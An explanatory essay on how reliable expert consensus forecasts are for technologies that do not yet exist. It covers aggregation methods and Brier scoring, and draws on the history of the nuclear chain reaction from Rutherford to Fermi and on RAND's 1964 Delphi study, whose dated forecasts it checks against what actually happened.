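# Expert consensus as a guide to technologies that do not yet exist

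## What an expert consensus forecast claims and how it is scored

An expert consensus forecast is a single prediction that combines the separate judgments of a group of specialists. Governments, investors and research funders ask for such forecasts when they must plan for a technology that does not yet exist, such as a fusion power station or a machine that can do any job a person can. The consensus is usually a middle value, such as the median of the years the specialists gave, and the specialists may disagree widely.

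A planner deciding how far to trust an expert consensus forecast lacks the usual grounds for trusting an expert. A doctor who gives a prognosis has seen the disease in other patients, but nobody has yet seen the unbuilt technology arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes this point about AI researchers, who know the systems well but have no track record of predicting human-level AI because it has not happened before. The US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* acknowledges that nobody can tell whether a forecast is accurate by inspecting it in advance. Planners therefore have to rely on older forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and on what statisticians have learned about group judgments in general.

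### Can, will and when

"Experts agree that it is coming" can mean that the technology is feasible, so it could be built if someone chose to build it. It can also mean that someone will build it, which depends on money, law and rival technologies as well. Both are outcome forecasts, which have no date attached. A timing forecast estimates when, ideally with a probability for each of several years.

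An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Five aircraft engineers consider an airliner that crosses the Atlantic on batteries alone.

| Engineer | Could be built | Built by 2040 | Built by 2070 | Ever built | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 2040 |
| Ben | 97% | 30% | 75% | 90% | 2050 |
| Carla | 97% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 2070 |
| Dev | 96% | 2% | 15% | 70% | 2120 |
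| Emil | 96% | 3% | 10% | 30% | never |

The five engineers are practically unanimous that a battery airliner is feasible, but their dates for it are eighty years apart, not counting Emil, who thinks hydrogen will take the market and nobody will bother with batteries. A newspaper could truthfully report that all five believe in the battery airliner and that their median date is 2070, and most readers would think the engineers also agreed on the date.

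The delay between a technology's first appearance and its wider effects further complicates real forecasts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI system first has a capability, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, though software may well spread faster.

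Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, complain that debates on the subject conflate how fast AI will improve, how that will affect the economy and what governments should do about it. They therefore asked economists, AI specialists and others to forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to estimate the probability of each scenario. The separate questions revealed, as a single question about growth in 2050 could not have, that most of the experts' disagreement about the economy came from their views of what very capable AI would do to it. Much less came from their views of how soon such AI would arrive.

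### Turning many answers into one

The simplest way to form a consensus is to take the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The median ignores wild guesses, but it also ignores much of the information in reasonable answers. If Dev and Emil changed their answers to 2080 and 2090, the engineers' median would still be 2070.

A median also hides the views of people who do not expect the technology at all. In the survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), some participants wrote in the comment box that their extreme dates meant "never" or "not possible", but a median treats these answers as predictions that the technology will arrive late. A median does not show how widely experts disagree either. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter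 of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

The main alternative is to average probabilities instead of picking a middle date. Each expert *i* supplies a curve F*ᵢ*(*t*), the probability that the event has happened by year *t*, and the pooled forecast is the plain average of the curves:

F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F*ₙ*(*t*)] / *n*

Statisticians call this the linear pool. For the battery airliner it gives 19% by 2040, while the median of the five probabilities is only 10%. The pool is higher because it reflects how strongly Ana and Ben expect an early date, which matters to someone who has to prepare for one. By 2070 the pool gives 48%, close to the median of 50%. The pooled probability that the airliner ever arrives levels off at 73%, so the forecast still reflects Emil's doubt.

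A pooled curve can also have several humps when a group has split into camps, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). But a reader who sees only the 48% figure cannot tell whether all five people gave answers near 48% or, as here, answers ranging from 10% to 90%.

Pooling also has a technical flaw. If each expert's stated range is as wide as it should be given what that expert knows, the linear pool is too wide, because it adds the differences between experts to the uncertainty each has already stated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that the excess depends on how much the experts disagree. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width may help.

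One can instead average the experts' 10% years, their 50% years, and so on for each level of probability. This quantile average gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), though it can still be too wide. It also requires a 50% year from every expert, and Emil does not have one.

The method of combining forecasts changes published results. Karger and colleagues report medians as their main figures and use pooled distributions to show disagreement. For American growth up to 2030 under rapid AI progress, the median economist's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 1.2% to 5.5% a year. Pooling the same economists' distributions widens the range to 1.2% to 6.4%.

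The method of combining answers also mattered in the survey of machine learning researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The survey team fitted a gamma curve, a smooth rising curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three answers. Taking the median of those numbers across respondents produced a steeper consensus curve, implying more certainty about the date, than averaging the respondents' probabilities year by year. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so one fitted to Emil's answers would show him expecting the battery airliner rather late, and could not show any doubt that it will ever arrive.

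Before relying on "the experts say 2070", it is worth finding out how someone arrived at the number and how they worded the question, since wording alone can change the answers (a framing effect).

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast of 70% is not refuted if the event does not happen, but a forecaster's record over many forecasts can be checked. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the other probabilities match their frequencies too.

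Weather forecasters have the longest experience of this kind of checking. Their shared guide, the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, uses the term "reliability" for calibration and warns that a single probability forecast is hard to verify by itself. A consensus on one unbuilt technology is a single forecast, so the same difficulty applies.

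Calibration is not enough, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A good score should also reward telling the wet days from the dry ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that most forecasting studies now use. In its modern yes-or-no form it is

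Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are double today's.)

Suppose an expert made three forecasts for the next five years. She gave a 90% chance to a driverless taxi service in her city, 60% to a new malaria vaccine and 20% to lab-grown steak in supermarkets. Only the taxi service arrived. The squared gaps between her forecasts and the outcomes are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04. Their sum is 0.41, which divided by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Most of the penalty comes from the vaccine forecast. If she had forecast 50% each time, she would have scored 0.25, which is worse.

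Brier worried that forecasters would announce whatever scored best instead of what they believed. His score, where lower is better, gives them no reason to do so. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating her confidence worsens her expected score. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

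Scoring a forecast requires resolution, a decision under rules fixed in advance on whether the event has happened. It also requires waiting until the end of the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, so a forecast for 2050 cannot be scored until 2050.

Undated forecasts are even harder to score. A forecast that something will be possible one day has no deadline, so it can come true but never fail. A claim that something is impossible is proved wrong if somebody does it and otherwise stays open. Any collection of outcome forecasts that came true therefore makes optimists look a little too accurate, because their misses have not yet been counted.

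### Why a score needs a yardstick

Whether 0.14 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. According to the WMO guide, the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. If one of twenty hoped-for breakthroughs arrives on time, a forecaster who gave each a 0% chance scores 0.05, which looks excellent even though he failed to predict the one that happened.

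The remedy is to score a simple rule on the same questions. The guide's skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the rule's. On the expert's three questions, the rule "nothing changes" forecasts 0% each time and scores 0.33, so her skill is 1 − 0.137/0.333, or about 0.59. A skill of zero would mean that her forecasts were no better than the rule's, and a negative skill would mean that they were worse.

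The natural benchmark for a rain forecast is the long-run frequency of rain. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. A technology that does not exist has no long-run frequency, which leaves two common benchmarks, "no change" and trend extrapolation. Trend extrapolation continues a measured past trend, as when people projected computing power from Moore's law. The National Academies caution that such a projection is only as good as the assumption that the forces behind the trend will persist. It also needs something to measure. The number of fusion plants selling power has been zero every year, so extending that trend gives a forecast of zero forever, which would be right until the first plant sold power.

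Crude as they are, these rules are hard to beat. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 specialists and practised forecasters to predict events bearing on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, of 172, with known outcomes. Individual participants failed to beat either "no change" or the continued trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that duly did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Experts on energy have fared no better with costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*

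 reports that experts did poorly when asked directly for the future cost of new energy technologies, and that projections from experience curves, which track how cost falls as production accumulates, did better.

### What pooling can and cannot do

The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is encouraging for consensus. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that the existing trend would continue.

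Averaging experts' forecasts improves accuracy when their errors cancel. Suppose one expert says 2040, another says 2060 and the technology arrives in 2050. Each is off by ten years, but their average is exactly right. The review *Forecasting* (2020) calls this bracketing, because the two estimates lie on either side of the truth. If the technology arrives in 2070, the experts are off by thirty and ten years and their average is off by twenty, which is no better than picking one of them at random would do on average. Averaging never does worse than that, so there is little reason not to do it.

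Combining experts' forecasts works fairly well for familiar quantities. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) examined more than ten thousand forecasting contests among professional economists. The crowd's relative error averaged around 20%, compared with 31% for a standard statistical algorithm and 15% for the winner of each contest. Nobody could have identified the winners beforehand. The paper also found that the economists' judgments did not scatter evenly around the true value, as they would have to for their errors to cancel completely.

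How much cancels depends on how alike the errors are. Suppose each expert's error has variance *s*² and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* experts is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*², which comes to

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Suppose *s* is ten years and *n* is 100. With independent errors (*r* = 0), the variance falls to 0.01*s*² and the typical error of the average is one year. With *r* = 0.5, the variance is 0.505*s*² and the typical error is 7.1 years. Asking ten thousand experts instead of a hundred still leaves it at 7.1 years, because the part of the variance that comes from errors the experts share, *rs*², does not depend on *n*.

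A hundred experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". An estimation experiment in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* fits this pattern. Accuracy rose with the size of the crowd, but adding people beyond about twenty made very little difference.

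Surveying more experts does not correct a mistake they all share. If everyone in a field has read the same papers and overlooked the same obstacle, the thousandth answer repeats the error in the first. The narrow margin of error on a big survey shows how precisely the survey measured opinion in the field, but that opinion may be decades out. A bias common to the whole group, such as a habit of naming dates fifteen years too early, is worse still, because it adds its full square to the expected squared error however many experts take part. For an unbuilt technology, *r* is also unknown. It could be calculated in the estimation experiment because the forty questions had known answers.

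*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. Most crowds meet this low standard, including a group of sports bettors whose predictions were biased and, even when combined, not particularly accurate. The paper also shows mathematically that adding a less skilled person whose errors follow a different pattern from everyone else's can improve a panel more than adding another skilled person who thinks like the rest.

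### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has built the technology yet, so survey organisers have to select experts by a proxy for expertise, such as publications or employer. Karger and colleagues drew economists from citation rankings and leading departments, and AI staff from companies with the largest or best-performing models. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met the criteria on a final check. The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, and a larger share were European. The team reweighted the answers for experience and region, which changed the results little, but weighting cannot correct for a difference in outlook that nobody recorded.

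Three kinds of forecaster appear below. Practitioners research or build the technology in question. Safety researchers work mainly on the dangers of AI and how to prevent them. Superforecasters have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on world politics. In the study by Karger and colleagues, most of them had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services.

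Practitioners and safety researchers know the subject but seldom have a scored record of predicting it. Superforecasters have scored records, but on other subjects and over much shorter periods. How well subject knowledge or general forecasting skill carries over to long-range technology forecasts has to be tested. Members of each group may also lean the same way. People tend to enter a field because they think it will succeed or because they think it is dangerous, so a poll of one profession can be nearly unanimous for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

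## Physicists and the nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Nine years later a team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with nuclear bombs. This has become the standard cautionary tale about experts and future technology. People who tell it usually conclude that the greatest experts of the day declared nuclear energy impossible and were wrong, but the record is more complicated, starting with what Rutherford said.

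### What Rutherford said

Newspapers reported Rutherford's speech differently. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the *New York Times* version, in which he dismissed the use of atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London *Times* report did not include that qualification. According to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, it quoted Rutherford as calling the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". A Calgary newspaper, cited on the quotation page *Ernest Rutherford*, included a further remark that the knowledge might "some day" be of practical value.

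The most pessimistic version of Rutherford's view appears in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of him, quoted in an editors' note to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). Rutherford doubts that anyone can control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent and adds, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

Only Eve's version belongs in a list of expert errors, because it forecast an outcome and was wrong. The first version was a true statement about the equipment of 1933. Rutherford may well have said both things in one speech.

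### Why beams lose and chains can win

Rutherford had good grounds for the narrower claim. In 1932 two of his staff, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had split lithium nuclei by firing accelerated protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), far more than the proton had carried. But protons almost always missed, because a nucleus is a tiny target and its positive charge repels the positively charged proton. According to figures Rutherford gave in a 1936 lecture, reported by Badash and colleagues, only one proton in a hundred million succeeded. At 1 MeV per proton, the experimenters put in 100 million MeV for every 17 MeV released, or nearly six million times as much energy as they got out. To break even, they would have needed one proton in 17 to hit. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a higher success rate of one direct hit in a million, but even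 at that rate the energy put in would have been about 59,000 times the energy released.

Experimenters have to supply every projectile in a beam experiment, whereas each step of a chain reaction releases the projectiles for the next. Neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered at the Cavendish in 1932, suit this purpose because they have no charge, so the nucleus does not repel them.

Let *k* be the average number of further reactions that each reaction causes. One reaction leads to *k* in the next generation, *k*² in the one after and *kⁿ* in the *n*th. If *k* is 0.9, a chain averages ten reactions, including the first, before it dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the hundredth generation alone has nearly 14,000 reactions, and the number is still rising. A small change in *k* around 1 therefore determines whether the reaction is only of laboratory interest or can run a power station.

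When *k* is 2, the number of fissions doubles at each step. Edward Teller explained in an interview for Web of Stories that ten steps give a thousand, and twenty steps give a million. A kilogram of uranium-235, the material used in the Hiroshima bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so about eighty doublings would split practically all of them if the metal stayed together long enough. In a bomb, each step takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole sequence takes less than a millionth of a second, and half the energy comes from the last doubling.

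Rutherford's remark was correct for single reactions, as Europhysics News (2011) points out, but not for a chain reaction. In 1933, however, nobody knew of a reaction that could produce one.

### Doubters and dissenters

Other famous physicists had the same doubts. On a visit to Pittsburgh in December 1934, Albert Einstein compared bombarding atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds, and a newspaper ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, told the Royal Danish Academy in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant practical nuclear energy seemed.

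Physicists disagreed about whether nuclear energy could be harnessed. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators at Berkeley, told a reporter in 1933 that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". The Soviet theorist Lev Landau said in 1934 that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more neutrons would solve the problem. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. Nobody polled physicists on the question, so there is no median forecast to score. A poll in 1935 would probably have shown a pessimistic median and considerable disagreement.

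Hardly anyone predicted when atomic energy would arrive. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that it was inevitable, but that it might come soon or take a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected it eventually, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. Both were right that it would come, but Vernadsky's timing was too vague to help anybody plan, and Haldane was wrong that travel to the Moon would come first.

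### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin after the Reichstag fire, was annoyed by Rutherford's speech when he read about it in the London papers. He recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction if the mass was large enough. He had not yet worked in nuclear physics and did not know which element it might be.

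Szilard's first attempts to win support went badly. He proposed to Rutherford a two-stage chain using charged particles, which had the same inefficiency Rutherford had just complained about. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," he told Teller. In March 1934 he began applying for patents on a neutron chain. He had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs, and he assigned the chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

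The patent, which became public in 1949, shows how far Szilard still was from a working chain reaction. In its main example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single neutron and releases a double one. No stable double neutron exists. Even if one did, each reaction would supply just one particle for the next, so *k* could not exceed 1 and the chain would never grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two ordinary ones. That chain would multiply, but each such reaction uses up about 1.7 MeV instead of releasing energy. His faith in beryllium was understandable, because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong and made beryllium appear unstable.

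Szilard came closer in his first patent application, where he named uranium and thorium among the unstable elements that might support a chain reaction carried by neutrons alone. But he inferred their instability from their ordinary radioactivity and did not foresee that a uranium nucleus could split in two.

Whether physicists should have believed Szilard depends on the claim. He was right that a chain reaction would be possible if a suitable element existed, and Landau reached the same conclusion. His claim to know of such an element was a bad guess. British physicists considered his scheme unworkable. Weart confirms in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time would not have worked, so declining to invest in a beryllium reactor in 1935 was the right decision.

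Some tests would still have been worth running. Szilard wanted £2,000 to build apparatus and hire someone to test all ninety-two elements, and a sponsor could have considered that a fair price even while thinking success unlikely. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The search would eventually have reached uranium, but it might not have settled the question. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, for example, had been bombarding uranium with neutrons since 1934 and had mistaken the products for new, heavier elements.

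By the end of 1938 Szilard had also given up. Indium, another candidate for a chain reaction, had failed, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

### From fission to the bomb

That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 MeV, and called the process fission. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

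Badash and colleagues trace physicists' surprise at fission to an assumption that nearly everyone in the field shared. In four decades of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei lose only small fragments, and none was prepared to believe that a large piece could break off. A poll of nuclear physicists in 1937 would have reflected the same mistaken assumption, however many it included.

Szilard, now in New York, cancelled his letter to the Admiralty. He expected the fragments to release spare neutrons, and he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University who had publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933, to warn Fermi that the work should stay secret. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and hence of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that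 this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The exchange comes from recollections that Szilard taped some twenty years later.

On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons released by fission, and Fermi's team detected them too. According to Weart, the Columbia groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. At two per fission, half the neutrons must split another nucleus to keep *k* at 1, and the rest may escape or be absorbed by other atoms without splitting them. The true figure is about 2.5, so only two in five neutrons must split another nucleus.

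Frisch had at first rejected the idea of a chain reaction, reasoning that uranium deposits would not exist if one were possible. Rutherford had used a similar argument in a 1922 letter, writing that atomic disintegration, if feasible, "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1972 French scientists discovered that a chain reaction had in fact occurred naturally in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago.

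Once a chain reaction seemed plausible, experts doubted the bomb instead. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and Bohr had worked out that slow neutrons split the rare uranium-235. In April 1939 he argued that nobody could separate enough of it: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Joliot-Curie's group in Paris also thought a bomb was many years away, if it ever came. Weart considers them entirely correct about the bomb physicists then imagined, which was a mass of natural uranium weighing tons.

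Early in 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235. The previous autumn, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Peierls had published a theory of critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. He had left numbers out of his formulae because the measurements were still rough. He and Frisch now did the calculation. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) first acknowledged earlier arguments that "seemed to exclude" a bomb, then described a possibility those arguments had overlooked. In the Nuclear Museum's copy of the text, they put the critical size at about one pound and judged the difficulties of separating uranium-235 "by no means insuperable".

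Frisch and Peierls's estimate of one pound was far too low. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is around 50 kilograms, roughly a hundred times as much. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* nevertheless finds the analysis fundamentally sound, and a factory can still produce 50 kilograms and an aircraft can carry it. The memorandum revived a British project that was close to collapse and helped to spur the American one.

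On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Fermi's team started, controlled and shut down a chain reaction in a pile of natural uranium and graphite. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes a careful, quantitative experiment in which Fermi chose every precaution and measurement. The bombs followed in the summer of 1945, after the United States had spent about two billion dollars. Bohr had been more or less right about how much effort a bomb would take, but he had not expected a country to make that effort.

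### What Rutherford may have thought in private

*Advent calendar #23* summarises the historian John Jenkin's defence of Rutherford. Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew there might be other ways to release nuclear energy, particularly with neutrons, and that his later public denials were a "deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon.

In his 1936 lecture, Rutherford said that the neutron "opens up new possibilities", if only somebody could produce slow neutrons in quantity with little energy. This nearly describes what a chain reaction does.

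The second point is harder to accept, though it has some support. Rutherford said in 1916 that he hoped nobody would release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he also suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether that was a serious hint or idle talk. But the 1922 letter, in which he added that he slept soundly, was private, so he had no obvious reason to disguise his views there. He also described the promise of slow neutrons in a public lecture and then in *Nature*, which would have been unwise if he was trying to conceal it. The simpler reading is that Rutherford doubted the known methods, disliked newspaper hype and kept an open mind about neutrons.

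### The usual moral

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website as a supplement to a 2025 book warning of catastrophe from AI, places Fermi's "Nuts!" directly after Szilard's idea of 1933, although more than five years and the discovery of fission came between them. Its main lesson is that even a renowned expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. The criticism of "Nuts!" is fair, since the word suggests a probability well below Fermi's 10%. But the supplement also treats Fermi as having been wrong about chain reactions. His 10% forecast earns a poor Brier score of 0.81, but a single forecast of that kind cannot show that he was wrong. Rabi objected to what Fermi proposed to do about the 10% chance, not to the number itself.

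The case shows a weakness in forecasts that a technology will never work. Rutherford correctly ruled out proton beams as a practical source of energy, and early skeptics correctly ruled out a bomb made from tons of natural uranium. But "not likely ever" also depended on the premise that nobody would find a better method, which measurements of proton beams could not support. A planner who hears that something is impossible should ask whether the expert is relying on a law of nature, which would rule out every method, or on the failings of the methods already tried.

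The optimists' reasons were no better. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would light bicycle lamps, and newspapers soon claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic masses were the basis for much of the discussion, hoped in 1922 to get energy by turning hydrogen into helium. The optimists were right that atomic energy would come, but none of them had predicted fission.

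### Which mistakes become famous

One dramatic failure does not show how often experts fail. Writers remember Rutherford's remark because it proved so wrong, and they forget the many times a physicist dismissed an idea that came to nothing. This is selection bias, because whether we hear of an example depends on how it turned out.

Suppose experts dismiss 200 proposed technologies and are wrong about ten, and someone writes a book about those ten. Every expert in the book is wrong, although the true error rate is 5%. If the experts had been wrong about 180, the author could have picked the ten best stories and written much the same book, so readers could not tell from the book whether to trust experts nearly always or hardly ever. Szilard and Rutherford's remark are both famous because the chain reaction turned out to be possible, and inventors who never find what their idea needs to work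 seldom get biographies.

Physicists who dismissed cold fusion were right. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in a jar at room temperature, without the enormous heat that controlled fusion normally requires. Many physicists rejected the claim within weeks. The known reaction produces roughly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, enough to kill anyone who stood beside the jar for long, but the chemists were in good health. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. None has appeared since. Like Rutherford, the critics had argued from the reactions they knew, but this time no unknown reaction proved them wrong.

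To estimate how often expert forecasts are wrong, someone would have to collect them before the outcomes were known and include the uninteresting ones. One story on each side does not establish that the error rate is 50%.

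## Expert panels asked to date inventions, from RAND in 1964 to Japan's national surveys

In 1964 RAND, which then worked largely for the US Air Force, published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. Gordon and Helmer (1964) had asked panels of specialists what people would invent over the next fifty years, and when. Those fifty years have passed, so the forecasts can now be checked.

### How the Delphi method works

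Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to get a group opinion without holding a meeting. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, traces its central idea, repeated questioning with feedback, to his 1953 work with Helmer. They distrusted committees because the most talkative members sway the group, although how much people talk has little to do with what they know. Much of the discussion also serves the members' own interests, and people give way to a majority even when they can see it is wrong. Gordon and Helmer add that people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public.

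A Delphi study tries to keep the exchange of information and get rid of the meeting:

1. The organisers question each expert separately, and nobody learns who gave which answer.
2. They calculate the median date and the quartiles, which are the dates that cut off the earliest quarter and the latest quarter of the answers.
3. They send these figures to everyone and ask those whose answers lie outside the quartiles to explain themselves.
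4. They pass the explanations round without names and ask the question again.
5. After the last round, the median serves as the group's forecast, and the gap between the quartiles shows how much disagreement is left.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and typically returned 14 or 15 replies per round.

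In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel for inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the replies yielded 49 items. In the second, each member assigned probabilities to a series of periods for each item, and Gordon and Helmer used these to calculate the year by which that member gave the invention an even chance of existing. In the third, they reported rough agreement on ten items and asked members to think further about another 17. The fourth included the minority's reasons on the items still in dispute.

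One item was the correction of hereditary defects by altering genes. Its median date started at 1993, with quartiles of 1982 and 2033, and later moved to 2000. A minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to treat an embryo they could not reach. In the next round, the panel read this objection and kept its median at 2000, with quartiles of 1990 and 2010. It was right to do so, because in 2000 a French team reported that it had repaired the immune systems of infants by adding a working gene to cells from their bone marrow, without treating embryos.

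Other answers were less stable. The median date for widely accepted drugs that change the personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in three rounds, all within a year. Gordon and Helmer could not tell why the date had moved, because they had made the wording more precise and some of the panelists were different.

### Twelve of the 1964 forecasts

Gordon and Helmer showed most of their results as bars on a chart, but they gave numerical dates for about two dozen forecasts. The later quartile date has now passed for fifteen of these. Three of the fifteen are worded too loosely to settle (reliable weather forecasts, cheap and effective contraception, and the inspection of satellites by astronauts). The other twelve are below.

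| Forecast | Median | Quartiles | What happened | Within the quartiles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned craft able to inspect and destroy satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | Soviet interceptor succeeded in a test, 1968 | Yes |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat network covered the globe, 1969 | Yes |
| New synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | Carbon fibre and Kevlar came into use, about 1970 | Yes |
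| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Computers tracked most controlled American traffic, about 1975 | Roughly |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Common in business by the 1990s, not in national planning | Roughly |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Prozac and similar antidepressants, about 1990 | Roughly |
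| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station yet | No |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Language models, 2020s | No |
| Substantial control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet | No |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not yet | No |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet | No |
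| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear successes, 2000 | Yes |

On a generous reading, eight of the twelve forecasts were right on outcome, and in seven cases the true date fell between the quartiles. Three of these count as right only on that reading, because controllers do not track every aircraft, computers do not plan national economies, and people take Prozac for depression rather than to acquire a new personality. Without those three, only five were right on outcome and four on timing.

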